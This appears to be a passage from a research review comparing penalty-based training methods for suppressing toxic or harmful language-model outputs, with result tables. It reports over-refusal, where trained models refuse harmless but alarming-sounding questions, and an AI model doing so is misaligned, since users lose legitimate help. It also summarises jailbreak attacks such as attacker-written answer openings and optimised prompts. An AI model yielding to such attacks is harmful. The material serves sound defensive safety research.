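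This is good evidence that a penalty can lower the probability of wordings that training never included, but only for wordings close to the trained ones, since many of the unseen sentences differ from a trained one by a word or two. Both lists are also fixed, so the experiment cannot show whether probability moved to insults on neither list.

Words such as "you" and "are" appear in many of the insults, so the penalty also lowered their probability in ordinary conversation. He and Glass fixed this by exempting six common words and the end marker, so that in "i hate you" only "hate" receives the penalty. Even then, almost every word of a malicious sentence lost probability. In "i shall take my revenge", they would have preferred the penalty to affect only "take my revenge".

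They also used the loss against bland replies, this time with negative examples sampled from the model itself. Before this training, the Switchboard chatbot gave the same reply to 37.4% of test inputs. Penalising any reply that exceeded a set share of recent outputs cut that figure to 9.8%. At first the chatbot also began to ramble ungrammatically, because every negative example ends with the end marker, so the penalty made that marker too unlikely. Reducing the penalty on the marker to a tenth fixed this. The new replies were more varied, but some had nothing to do with the input, so part of the probability taken from the overused replies had gone to irrelevant text.

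### Contradictions and "baked-in" safety

Li and colleagues applied the unlikelihood loss to four faults in chatbots: copying phrases from earlier in the conversation, repetition within a reply, overuse of common words, and contradictions. None of these is harmful text, but two of the experiments are relevant to how penalties work.

In the contradiction experiment, the original model assigned a higher probability to contradictory replies than to neutral ones, with a perplexity of 12.5 against 36.7. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to contradictions sharing many words with the statements they contradict. Unlikelihood training raised the perplexity of contradictions to 248.9, but raised that of neutral replies only to 39.4 and that of ordinary conversation from 11.4 to 11.9. The increase for contradictions makes a ten-token contradiction about 10 trillion times less likely.

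The effect was much weaker when the model was given a full conversation instead of a single sentence. In that setting, the perplexity of contradictions rose from 35.9 to 63.5, which makes a ten-token contradiction about 300 times less likely. Both results are for prewritten contradictions, so they don't show how often the chatbot contradicts itself in its own words.

In the word-frequency experiment, Li and colleagues divided the vocabulary into four classes by how often people use each word, and penalised words that the model used more than people do. The experiment is unusual because it shows where the probability removed from those words went.

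| Share of words in replies | Human | Before | After, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 40.0% | 49.1% | 39.9% |
| Medium | 30.0% | 28.2% | 33.9% |
| Rare | 20.0% | 15.7% | 18.8% |
| Rarest | 10.0% | 6.8% | 7.3% |

The share of frequent words fell by 9.2 percentage points. More than half of that went to the next most common class, which ended above the human level, while the rarest words gained only half a point. This fits the prediction that the most probable alternatives gain most from a penalty. The strongest penalty also raised perplexity on ordinary conversation from 11.4 to 14.4.

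The same research group at Facebook at first handled abusive language without a penalty. The "baked-in" method of Xu and colleagues trains the chatbot to change the subject, for example by offering to talk about paddleboarding, one of 1,087 safe topics. The chatbot learns to do this both when the last message is unsafe and when the original reply in the training data was unsafe.

Deleting the unsafe examples would be easier, but a chatbot trained without them may not know how to respond to abuse. Xu and colleagues note that their models often copy from the input, so such a chatbot might repeat a user's offensive words. They report that the baked-in model was safer than existing chatbots and just as engaging.

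### The CRINGE loss

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, combined a penalty with a replacement that the model itself supplies. The name stands for "contrastive iterative negative generation". At each position of an unwanted reply, the method works as follows:

1. The model computes a logit for every possible next token.
2. The method takes the five tokens with the highest logits, leaving out the unwanted one.
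3. It samples one of these five according to their probabilities.
4. The loss compares the logit s⁺ of the sampled token with the logit s⁻ of the unwanted token:

loss = log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺)).

The loss is close to zero when the sampled token is far ahead of the unwanted one, and large when it is far behind. If the two tokens have probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, each training step lowers the unwanted logit and raises the sampled one in proportion to

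p⁻ / (p⁻ + p⁺).

When the unwanted token has probability 0.0001 and the sampled token has probability 0.9, this comes to about 0.0001, so the push fades for rare tokens much as it does with unlikelihood. But unlikelihood spreads the upward push over all the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities, whereas CRINGE gives all of it to the sampled token.

That token comes from the model's own top choices, and nothing in the loss checks whether it is safe. The invented model from the theory section that mostly complies has probabilities of 0.10 for a refusal, 0.50 for harmful answer A and 0.40 for harmful answer B. When CRINGE penalises A, it picks B as the replacement four times out of five, and one step of size 1 then raises the total probability of harmful answers from 90% to 90.8%. When it picks the refusal instead, the total falls to 72.8%. In the model that mostly refuses, it picks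 the refusal about 96% of the time. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the model is already good enough to offer reasonable alternatives. They also train on good replies with the ordinary likelihood loss, which makes the top choices more likely to be safe.

The full method repeats this process. After the first round of training, the model writes replies to the training prompts, a classifier labels each one as safe or unsafe, and the labelled replies join the training data for a second round. The new negative examples are therefore mistakes the model made after the first round.

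To test CRINGE, Adolphs and colleagues gave a chatbot with 400 million parameters abusive comments from Wikipedia discussions and counted how many of its replies a classifier labeled safe. They compared CRINGE with unlikelihood and with DIRECTOR, a model with a second output layer that classifies each possible next token as wanted or unwanted. The layer's scores adjust the model's probabilities during generation.

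| Safe replies to abusive comments | Main classifier | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 59.4% | 77.2% |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 93.8% |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 97.5% |
| DIRECTOR | 95.2% | 100.0% |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The main classifier also labelled the replies for the second round of CRINGE. A model trained on those labels can learn to produce unsafe replies that the classifier misses, which would raise its score without making it safer. The Perspective API, a separate toxicity-scoring service, provides a check. It rates even the original chatbot as much safer than the main classifier does, but its scores also show a benefit from the second round, which cut unsafe replies from 2.5% to 0.1%. They also show that one round of CRINGE leaves fewer than half as many unsafe replies as unlikelihood. The improvement is therefore not just an artefact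 of the main classifier, though the two detectors may miss some of the same abusive language. By the Perspective API's scores, CRINGE is no better than DIRECTOR.

The second round does not isolate the effect of the penalty either, because the replies that the classifier labels as safe enter the training data as good examples. Part of the gain may come from training the model to repeat them.

In the published examples, the CRINGE model answers several insults with "I'm sorry you feel that way" and then offers comfort or asks about pets. These replies are safe, and they suggest that the probability removed from harmful replies moved to a stock response. The model's replies to ordinary conversation matched human ones about as well as before, with a word-overlap score of 16.6 compared with 15.9 for the original chatbot.

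Adolphs and colleagues also measured contradictions in the chatbot's freely generated replies, which the earlier unlikelihood work had not done. A classifier judged 79.3% of the original chatbot's replies free of contradictions, compared with 92.3% after unlikelihood training and 96.5% after repeated CRINGE training. Unlikelihood training therefore removed well over half of the contradictions in the model's own replies, as well as making prewritten contradictions improbable.

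Khalatbari, Bang and colleagues (2023), in *Learn What NOT to Learn*, use whole probability distributions as negative examples. They first train two helper models, one on toxic conversations and one on safe ones. The main model learns from ordinary text, with extra loss terms that move its next-token probabilities away from the toxic helper's and towards the safe helper's. Since the toxic helper assigns a probability to every next token, the penalty can cover many wordings at once. Where the helpers give similar probabilities, as they may for common words, the two terms oppose each other, which should limit the kind of damage that He and Glass saw. Khalatbari and colleagues report up to four times less toxicity than comparison models, with more fluent and engaging replies.

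### Penalties during pretraining

All of these methods correct a model that has already learned to produce the unwanted text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tried to prevent it from learning this in the first place. They pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens of web text, while a classifier scored every sentence for toxicity. They compared standard training with several ways to use the scores:

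- **Filtering** drops the most toxic documents.
- **Unlikelihood** applies the ordinary likelihood loss to acceptable sentences and the unlikelihood penalty to toxic ones.
- **Conditional training** puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence and trains on all of them with the ordinary loss. When people use the model, the program supplies the "good" marker.

Two further methods, which gave more weight to sentences with better scores, performed poorly.

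Conditional training gave the best overall results. It reduced the average toxicity score of freely sampled text from 0.0141 with standard training to 0.0011, on a scale from 0 to 1, with little loss of ability. Korbak and colleagues also examined the most toxic samples, partly by measuring the expected highest score among 25 samples. The improvement held there too, and the worst samples from conditional training were less toxic than those from the other methods.

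The ranking changed when the researchers searched for prompts that provoke toxic text, which is called red-teaming. Another language model wrote prompts, they scored each one by the average toxicity of 512 sampled replies, and the highest-scoring prompts served as examples for the next batch. After ten rounds, the worst prompts they found had these scores.

| Training method | Average toxicity of replies to the worst prompt |
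|---|---|
| Standard | 0.96 |
| Conditional | 0.16 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.008 |

If a score above 0.5 counts as toxic, these averages imply that at least 92% of replies were toxic for the model averaging 0.96, at most 32% for the model averaging 0.16, and at most 1.6% for the model averaging 0.008. Unlikelihood training was therefore far more resistant than conditional training to the prompts this search found. It also gave the lowest toxicity scores on a fixed set of difficult prompts that did not come from the search.

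A likely reason is that conditional training still teaches the model to write toxic text after a "bad" marker, and a sufficiently hostile prompt may have some of the same effect as that marker. Unlikelihood training doesn't teach the model to write toxic text in any context.

Applying the penalty during pretraining may also have helped. Unlikelihood is weak against rare tokens, but this matters less when the penalty acts before toxic words have become likely. It only has to keep their probability from growing, and its effect strengthens as that probability rises.

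Unlikelihood training gave the model this resistance but considerably weakened its general language ability. Its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage was very low. After further training on a set of language-understanding tasks, it averaged 68.8 points, compared with 72.1 for standard training and 71.4 for conditional training. One possible cause is that the penalty covered too much text. The cut-off was a toxicity score of 0.00078, so a sentence with an estimated 0.1% chance of being toxic received the same penalty as a slur.

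The result also did not carry over to other kinds of unwanted text. When Korbak and colleagues trained models to avoid personal information such as names and email addresses, unlikelihood helped only slightly and was the least resistant method under red-teaming. They do not explain the difference. Perhaps toxic language relies on a limited set of words, which a penalty on individual tokens can suppress, whereas names and addresses are combinations of ordinary tokens that the model has to produce elsewhere.

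They also tested whether the scores help as much when introduced late, by training models normally on half of the data and switching to the new methods for the rest. On personal information, conditional training from the start reached a score of 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for the best late switch. The model that used the scores throughout was also harder to red-team. It took ten rounds to reach the level that a fine-tuned model reached after one.

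### Understanding without generating

Filtering toxic text out of the training data makes a model worse at recognising it. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, keep the text but change the loss on its most dangerous parts. They test a masked version, which applies no loss to high-risk tokens, and an unlikelihood version, which penalises the model for predicting them. In both, these tokens remain in the context and the model learns to predict the harmless text that follows, which requires some understanding of the high-risk tokens.

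They continued pretraining OLMo 1B on about 4 billion tokens of text. OLMo 1B is an open model whose developers had filtered its original training data for toxicity, and about 5% of the new text came from Reddit discussions that had failed the toxicity filter. For comparison, they trained one model on the same text with the ordinary loss. They measured generation by scoring replies to 2,000 prompts, and understanding by checking how well a simple classifier could detect toxic comments from the model's internal activity.

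Both versions produced less toxic text than the model with the ordinary loss, and their internal activity better predicted which comments were toxic. The advantage remained after the researchers trained the models to follow instructions. The original OLMo, which had seen none of the toxic Reddit text, generated the least toxic output but was the worst at recognising toxicity.

The penalty again affected harmless text. On non-toxic Reddit comments, perplexity was 17.9 with unlikelihood and 17.1 with masking, although the two models did equally well on general text. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the model avoid text that resembles Reddit, whether or not it is toxic. This fits the theoretical concern that a penalty may follow style instead of harm. The penalty was already limited to sentences that the classifier rated as almost certainly toxic, because a wider penalty had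 made the model worse.

A second experiment separates the effect of penalizing the unwanted text from the effect of not rewarding it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo on facts about fictitious authors and treated the authors' names as high-risk. They asked the model questions about the authors and counted how many answers contained a name.

| Training | Answers that contain a name | Fully correct answers |
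|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary loss on everything | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| No loss on names | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood on names | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The untrained model often copied the name from the question. Most of the reduction came from removing the reward for names, which cut their frequency from 34.3% to 4.1%. Adding the penalty cut the remaining frequency by nearly two thirds, to 1.5%.

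The probability removed from the names went largely to pronouns. When asked what an author was known for, the models answered that "she" was known for a particular genre. This met the experiment's aim of removing the names while keeping the facts. But if training against dangerous instructions had the same effect, it would fail, because the model would still give the same help in other words.

### What one score per prompt can measure

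Most of these experiments judge a single reply to each prompt, so the meaning of the result depends on how the model chose that reply. Adolphs and colleagues used beam search, which keeps the ten most probable partial replies at each step and returns the best complete one. Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding in their toxicity test. Both methods look for a highly probable reply, so the 99.9% for CRINGE shows that the model's highly probable replies became safe, but doesn't measure the total probability of harmful replies to each prompt.

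One sampled reply per prompt would be more informative. If the classifier is accurate, the share of harmful replies is an unbiased estimate of the average harmful mass across prompts. But that average could be 1% because every prompt has a harmful mass of 1%, or because one prompt in 100 always produces a harmful reply and the rest never do. A test with one reply per prompt has the same expected result in both cases, yet with 100 attempts per prompt, an attacker would get at least one harmful reply to about 63% of prompts in the first case and only 1% in the second.

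The classifier's accuracy also limits how small a value the test can detect. If the classifier wrongly flags one safe reply in 1,000, a model with no harmful mass would still score about 0.1%, so the test could not distinguish it from a model with a small harmful mass.

Korbak and colleagues came closer to measuring the total probability of harmful replies by sampling 512 replies to each red-teaming prompt. But they sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with a top-p threshold of 0.9, which excluded some low-probability tokens, so a toxic reply that begins with a 1% token might never appear in the samples.

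He and Glass computed the probabilities of sentences on a list instead of sampling replies, which can reveal an insult with a probability of one in a billion. This method can detect much rarer replies than any of the sampling tests, but only if they are on the list. Sampling can detect harmful replies in any wording if they are common enough to appear.

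## Fine-tuning experiments: penalties compared with refusal training

Unlike the early chatbots, larger models can give useful instructions for crimes, so developers usually train them to refuse. Adding a penalty on harmful answers is worthwhile only if it does something refusal training alone does not. The cleanest test is to train two models on the same data, one with the penalty and one without. Some well-known studies lack this comparison, and those that come close to it differ on how much the penalty adds.

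### Gradient ascent on harmful answers

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, were among the first to use gradient ascent against the harmful answers of large language models. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), needs good answers, which people often have to write. Harmful answers are cheaper to collect, because users report them and testers can gather them automatically. The paper argues that a single harmful answer can lose a user's trust, so developers with little money should stop harmful answers first, even if the model gives a blank reply instead.

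Their loss has three terms:

- gradient ascent on the harmful answer to a harmful question
- the ordinary likelihood loss on an irrelevant answer to the same question, picked at random from a set of harmless answers ("random mismatch")
- a term that keeps the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary questions close to those of the original model

The harmful questions and answers came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset. Each model was tested on 200 unseen questions from the same dataset, and a classifier judged its answers.

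| Training of OPT-1.3B | Harmful answers to unseen questions |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Fine-tuning on books | 34.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on PKU-SafeRLHF | 38% |
| Full RLHF | 7.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 3% |
| Gradient ascent and random mismatch | 7% |
| Gradient ascent and a fixed refusal | 3% |

Gradient ascent took about 2% of the computing time of RLHF. It beat RLHF by nine answers out of 200, which is weak evidence that it works better. The supervised baseline is also poor, since training on unrelated books reduced harmful answers slightly more. Yao and his co-authors did not train a model on the fixed refusal alone, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much the penalty contributed to the result in the last row.

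With ascent alone, the model answered harmful questions mostly with blank space or a repeated character, which shows where the probability went. Random mismatch made the replies more varied, and the fixed refusal made them sensible. The rate of harmful answers was low in all three cases, so the penalty removed the harmful answers and the other target determined what replaced them.

An earlier trial with ascent alone is more worrying. After about 200 small batches, the loss on the penalised answers had risen above 60, so the model was very unlikely to produce those wordings. Yet it still answered harmful questions harmfully, for instance by supplying insults that a user had asked for, and stopped only after about 1,000 batches. For much of the training, then, probability had moved from the penalised answers to other harmful ones. A developer who tracked only the loss on the penalised answers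 would have stopped too early. By the time the harmful answers disappeared, the model was also answering ordinary questions with nonsense, which is why the full method needs its other terms.

Yao and colleagues also found that when harmful and ordinary examples differ in format, a model can learn to output nonsense based on the format rather than the content. They matched the formats, but the two kinds of question still came from different datasets. The unseen harmful questions came from the same dataset as the training ones, so the model may have succeeded on them partly by recognizing that dataset's style.

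### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, studied why gradient ascent ruins models. They tried to make a Llama 2 chat model forget some of the 200 fictitious authors in TOFU, a set of questions and answers. Under gradient ascent, the model's general performance soon fell to zero and its answers became gibberish, because gradient ascent's push on the model never weakens. They proved that, for a simple logistic classifier, the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO).

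NPO takes the DPO loss and drops the preferred answer. Let r be the unwanted answer's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before training. The loss is

(2/β) · log(1 + r^β),

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. Its gradient is the gradient ascent gradient multiplied by

2 · r^β / (1 + r^β).

This factor equals 1 at the start, when r is 1, and shrinks as the answer becomes rarer.

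| Answer's probability compared with the start (r) | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 times lower | 100% | 89% | 18% |
| 100 times lower | 100% | 77% | 2% |
| 1 million times lower | 100% | 40% | 0.0002% |
| 10²⁰ times lower | 100% | 2% | almost 0% |

The choice of β matters because r is measured over the whole answer, so small changes per token compound. A 100-token answer becomes 100 times less likely when each token loses only 4.5% of its probability, and at that point the penalty with β = 1 has almost stopped. With β = 0.1, the penalty doesn't become that weak until each token has lost 37%. As β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent.

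The unlikelihood loss is weak against any rare token, whereas NPO weakens only when an answer has become rarer than it was before fine-tuning. NPO therefore initially pushes down an answer with a probability of one in a billion as strongly as a common one. This makes it better suited to suppressing rare answers, provided that the training data includes them.

When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors passed the test for meaningful forgetting while preserving most of the model's ability. The test statistically compares the model with one that never saw the forgotten authors. The resulting model answered questions about those authors with fluent false statements in the original format. That is a good result for forgetting facts, but an answer to a dangerous request might still be harmful if only its details changed, and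 the TOFU experiments do not cover such requests.

### From theft to bomb-making

In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) used NPO to defend against jailbreaks. They reasoned that attackers can disguise a harmful question in many ways, but the answers they want stay much the same. A penalty makes those answers less likely, so the model doesn't have to recognise each disguise, as it does with refusal training. They also asked whether a model that unlearns how to steal would lose other harmful abilities, such as how to build a bomb. They called this spread to other abilities the ripple effect.

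They took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, used 100 for training and held out the rest. For each training request, GPT-4o wrote a refusal and an uncensored version of Llama 3 wrote a harmful answer. They added 1,000 ordinary conversations but no jailbreak prompts. Their method, Safe Unlearning, minimises the sum of three losses, each with its own weight:

- the NPO loss on the harmful answers
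- the likelihood loss on the refusals
- the likelihood loss on the ordinary conversations

The refusal-trained model used only the last two, on the same data. Unless the weights also differed, the gap between the two models is the effect of the penalty.

| Held-out questions | Llama-3.1-8B: no defence | Refusal training | With penalty | Mistral-7B: no defence | Refusal training | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
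| Plain question | 25% | 17% | 0% | 67% | 34% | 1% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0.8% | 74.2% | 27.3% | 1.7% |
| Jailbreaks revised in response to the model | 80% | 69% | 15% | 73% | 65% | 26% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 87% | 88% | 0% | 92% | 85% | 0% |
| Perplexity of harmful answers | 1.71 | 1.74 | 589,000 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 763,000 |

The first four rows give the share of attacks that produced a harmful answer. Two further attacks, which optimise the prompt automatically, succeeded 68% to 84% of the time after refusal training and 1% to 5% of the time with the penalty. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. The pattern was the same for three Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, where hand-written jailbreaks succeeded 23% to 40% of the time after refusal training and less than 1% of the time with the penalty.

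In the row where the attacker writes the start of the answer, the attack's success rate on Llama fell from 88% to zero. The attack would have bypassed a penalty that only made opening words such as "Here's how" less likely, so the penalty must also have changed what the model writes later in an answer.

The strength of the penalty matters too. The researchers ran DPO on the same pairs with two values of β. On Llama, the weaker penalty raised the perplexity of held-out harmful answers only to 2.2, and hand-written jailbreaks still succeeded 24.1% of the time. The stronger penalty raised perplexity to 855,000 and cut the success rate to 0.2%.

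Removing the other terms had the effects expected from the earlier gradient ascent experiments. Without the refusal loss, both models answered harmful requests with meaningless repeated text, so the penalty alone did not supply a sensible replacement, as in the work of Yao and his co-authors. Without the ordinary conversations, Llama's score on a conversation test fell from 6.78 to 3.23 and Mistral's from 5.55 to 4.13.

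### Why the effect spreads

Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute the ripple effect to how models represent harmful text. They plotted the models' hidden states, the numbers a network computes internally for a piece of text, on a two-dimensional map. Plain harmful questions formed one cluster and their jailbreak versions formed others, which could explain why refusals learned on plain questions failed to carry over to the jailbreak versions. Harmful answers on different topics lay close together, away from harmless ones. The influence K between two harmful answers in Ren and Sutherland's formula would then be large, so a penalty on one would also lower the probability of the other.

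Individual token probabilities support this account. In an answer to an unseen request about hiring a killer, the probability of the word "criminal" fell from 0.51 to 0.00004. In a reply to another harmful request, the probability of the opening word "Here" fell from 0.23 to about 1 in 60 billion, but in a reply about business etiquette in Japan it stayed at 0.93. The model had become unlikely to begin a harmful answer with "Here" but could still use the word elsewhere.

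The map shows that the clusters exist, but no experiment changed the clustering to see whether the effect changed with it. The failures offer a partial test, since a penalty should spread less when harmful answers differ more. Many of the jailbreaks that still worked asked for open-ended text, such as an article arguing that disabled people burden the economy. Two such articles can use entirely different arguments, whereas two sets of bomb instructions share most of their steps. A separate test with 240 questions in 16 risk categories found other weak points, including subtle discrimination and requests whose harm depends on context. When harmful answers vary more, 100 negative examples appear to cover a smaller share of them.

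### Other explanations for the results

The rise in perplexity from 1.74 to 589,000 may partly reflect the style of the answers, so it does not prove that the model lost harmful knowledge it had never been trained to forget. The same uncensored model wrote both the harmful answers used for training and those used to measure perplexity, and Ren and Sutherland found that training treated answers from one source as closely related whatever their content. Measuring the perplexity of harmful answers by other writers, and of harmless answers by the same uncensored model, would help to settle the question. If the harmless answers had also become improbable, style would be the better explanation.

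This objection applies less to attack success, which depends on the trained model's own outputs. The fall from 54.3% to 0.8% must reflect a change in what the model writes, not only in how it scores text from other sources.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers also fine-tuned the undefended models on the ordinary conversations, which they note can weaken existing safety. The 67.8% success rate against Llama is therefore not the rate for the model its developer released, and it may exaggerate how much the defences improved on that model. This fine-tuning does not affect the comparison between refusal training and the penalty, because both used the same conversations.

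A larger gap is that the experiment did not sample rare outputs, because all the answers came from greedy decoding. With ten jailbreaks and 100 questions, 0.8% is eight harmful answers out of 1,000. The other 992 prompts could each have a 5% chance of producing a harmful answer under sampling and still give the same result. The perplexity figures make this less likely for answers similar to the measured ones, but they cannot rule it out for others. The experiment is strong evidence that the penalty changed the models' most likely answers to unseen questions, but much weaker evidence about rare answers.

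### Penalties set against the model's own answers

A developer can raise the probability of answers that the model already gives, instead of refusals written by another model. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) chose this approach in *Negating Negatives* because they found that a worrying share of the answers people had preferred in public datasets were themselves toxic, so training on them can reinforce harm. Their method, distributional dispreference optimisation (D2O), uses human labels only for the harmful answers.

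For each prompt, the method samples K answers from the model. Let rᵢ be the probability ratio for the i-th sampled answer, defined as in NPO, and let r₋ be the ratio for the harmful answer. The loss is

−log σ( (β/K) · Σ log rᵢ − α · log r₋ ),

where σ is the logistic function and α and β set the weight of each side. Training widens the gap between the model's own answers, taken as an average, and the harmful one. The average limits the damage if one of the sampled answers is bad. The researchers used 11 samples per prompt and set both weights to 0.1. While sampling, they also gave the model instructions, some of them moral ones, to make its answers safer and more varied.

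Researchers trained Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 14,000 prompts and scored its answers with a separate model trained to rate harm.

| Training of Alpaca-7B | Harmfulness (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.36 |
| Gradient ascent on harmful answers | 1.21 |
| Harmful answers only, with the NPO form of the loss | −0.91 |
| The model's own answers only, with the likelihood loss | −1.44 |
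| D2O without the sampling instructions | 1.09 |
| D2O | −4.27 |

D2O also beat DPO on the full human-labelled dataset, where DPO scored −3.16. GPT-4 rated D2O's answers above the original model's in 62% of comparisons. The answers became safer, but their helpfulness score fell from −11.86 to −13.17.

This design does not isolate the penalty's effect, because the run with only the model's own answers used a different loss and so is not simply D2O with the penalty removed. The penalty alone achieved about 40% of the total improvement, and the model's own answers alone achieved about 50%. But the run with only the model's own answers also badly damaged general knowledge, cutting a test score from 38.6 to 27.0.

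The run without the instructions is more useful for tracing where probability moves. It penalised the same harmful answers, but 95% of the improvement disappeared. Without the instructions, Alpaca's own answers were often harmful, so the loss made some harmful answers less likely and others more likely. CRINGE has the same weakness when a model's top choices are unsafe, because how well the penalty works in both methods depends on which text becomes more likely.

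Gradient ascent performed far worse here than in the experiments by Yao and his co-authors. Alpaca's general knowledge score only went from 38.61 to 38.63, which suggests that the training had changed the model very little. In the earlier trial, harmful answers stopped only long after the loss had risen sharply, so mild gradient ascent may fail even if stronger ascent works.

### Penalties on top of stronger refusal training

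In the ripple-effect experiments, refusal training taught a model to refuse only at the start of an answer. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, gave it a harder task. They placed the first few tokens of a harmful answer after the question and trained the model to refuse from there. Their method, DOOR, adds the NPO loss to this:

loss = −log P(refusal | question + start of harmful answer) + NPO loss on the harmful answer.

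The length of the harmful opening varies at random. The researchers also trained on ordinary questions to preserve the model's abilities.

To obtain harmful answers, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on 110 harmful examples and had it answer more harmful questions. The negative examples are therefore off-policy, but they come from a model similar to the one being trained. The safety data covered 400 prompts. One comparison model received the same refusal training, including the harmful openings, but without the NPO term. Of all the experiments, this comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the penalty.

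| Successful attacks | Original | Refusal training with harmful openings | With NPO added |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B**: attacker writes the start of the answer | 54.7% | 7.1% | 5.5% |
| Two kinds of automatically optimised prompt | 30.7%, 19.8% | 14.3%, 13.6% | 9.3%, 9.5% |
| Conversations that escalate over several turns | 52.1% | 51.1% | 48.9% |
| **Gemma-2-2B**: attacker writes the start of the answer | 34.6% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
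| Two kinds of automatically optimised prompt | 19.0%, 9.8% | 15.6%, 2.0% | 10.6%, 1.5% |
| Conversations that escalate over several turns | 55.4% | 50.5% | 52.5% |

Refusal training accounted for nearly all of the reduction in successful attacks when the attacker wrote the start of the answer. With the optimised prompts, the penalty removed about a third of the remaining successes, except in one case on Gemma where few remained. It made no clear difference to the escalating conversations. Each model had fewer than 100 of these, and the changes amounted to one or two conversations, in opposite directions.

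Much of the penalty's advantage in the ripple effect experiments may come from comparing it with weak refusal training. Ordinary refusal training left Llama-3.1 with an 88% failure rate when an attacker wrote the start of the answer, while refusal training with harmful openings left Llama-3 with 7.1%. The gap is large, but the models, questions and judges differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

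The small gains may also reflect a weak penalty. DOOR sets β to 0.5, so the NPO penalty falls to 2% of its starting strength once an answer is 10,000 times less likely than before training. A 100-token answer reaches that point when each token loses only about 9% of its probability. A lower β might have produced a larger effect. The test may also have been too easy, because Zhao and colleagues developed the optimised prompts and the escalating conversations against the original models and reused them on the trained ones. An attacker who adapted to each defence would probably succeed more often, but these results don't show which defence would weaken more.

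A second version of DOOR gives more weight to the refusal tokens that matter most, such as "cannot" after a harmful opening. This change to the refusal term, without a stronger penalty, lowered the attack success rate on Llama from 5.5% to 3.4% when the attacker wrote the start of the answer. On Gemma, it lowered the success rate of escalating conversations from 52.5% to 34.7%.

Xu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs*, made a similar comparison with the unlikelihood loss. Their method, PT-ALIGN, has the model write its own training data. With fewer than 50 human-written annotations as a guide, LLaMA2-13B produced 16,020 harmful instructions, each with a safe answer and a deliberately toxic one. The loss is

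−Σ log P(safe token) − λ · Σ log(1 − P(toxic token)),

with averaging over the tokens. The second sum starts at the first position where the two answers differ, so the penalty does not fall on an opening that they share. The researchers set λ to 0.4.

| Training of LLaMA2-13B | Harm score of written answers | Safer answer chosen | More helpful answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.21 | 74.1% | 81.4% |
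| Safe answers only | 0.43 | 98.3% | 76.3% |
| Safe answers and penalty | 0.30 | 98.3% | 81.4% |

The model in the middle row was trained on the same safe answers but not the toxic ones, so this experiment isolates the effect of the negative examples. Training on safe answers alone produced 93% of the fall in the harm score. Adding the penalty cut the remaining harm score by about 30%, and the model also regained its original helpfulness score.

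The last two columns come from a multiple-choice test that checks which of two answers the model assigns a higher probability. The test is small. The percentages are consistent with 58 questions on harmlessness and 59 on helpfulness, so the gain in helpfulness is three questions. Harmlessness scores for λ values of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 ranged from 94.8% to 98.3%, a difference of two questions, which is too small to identify the best λ.

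PT-ALIGN also reduced the success rate of automatically optimised jailbreaks from 29.4% to 0.5%, compared with 5.1% for Meta's released chat version of the same model. Xu and his co-authors give no figure for training on safe answers alone under this attack, so how much of the reduction came from the penalty is unknown. This omission matters because the difference was largest for jailbreaks in the ripple-effect experiments.

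### Over-refusal

A model can avoid harmful answers by refusing too many questions. Researchers measure this with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. In the ripple-effect experiments, Llama-3.1 refused 11 of 250 such questions (4.4%) after refusal training and 74 (29.6%) after Safe Unlearning. Since most people who ask such questions mean no harm, this is a serious drawback for a public chatbot.

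One likely cause is that the penalty generalises, which is also what makes it useful. If it lowers the probability of "Here's how" after any request that resembles a harmful one, some innocent requests will lose their helpful answers too, and the refusal loss trains the model to refuse instead. Whether this happens seems to depend more on a question's wording than on its subject. Zhang, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 plainly harmless questions that draw on the same knowledge as the harmful answers, such as how a city's water supply works. Llama still gave useful answers to 97% of them and Mistral to 99%.

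Over-refusal cannot account for all of the protection. On Mistral, the penalty raised it only from 5.6% to 7.2%, while the success of hand-written jailbreaks fell from 27.3% to 1.7%. Nor is the cost the same for every method:

| Over-refusal on XSTest | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Refusal training | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| DPO, weaker version | 8.8% | 17.6% |
| DPO, stronger version | 35.6% | 24.4% |
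| Safe Unlearning | 29.6% | 7.2% |
| Circuit Breaker | 5.2% | 10.0% |

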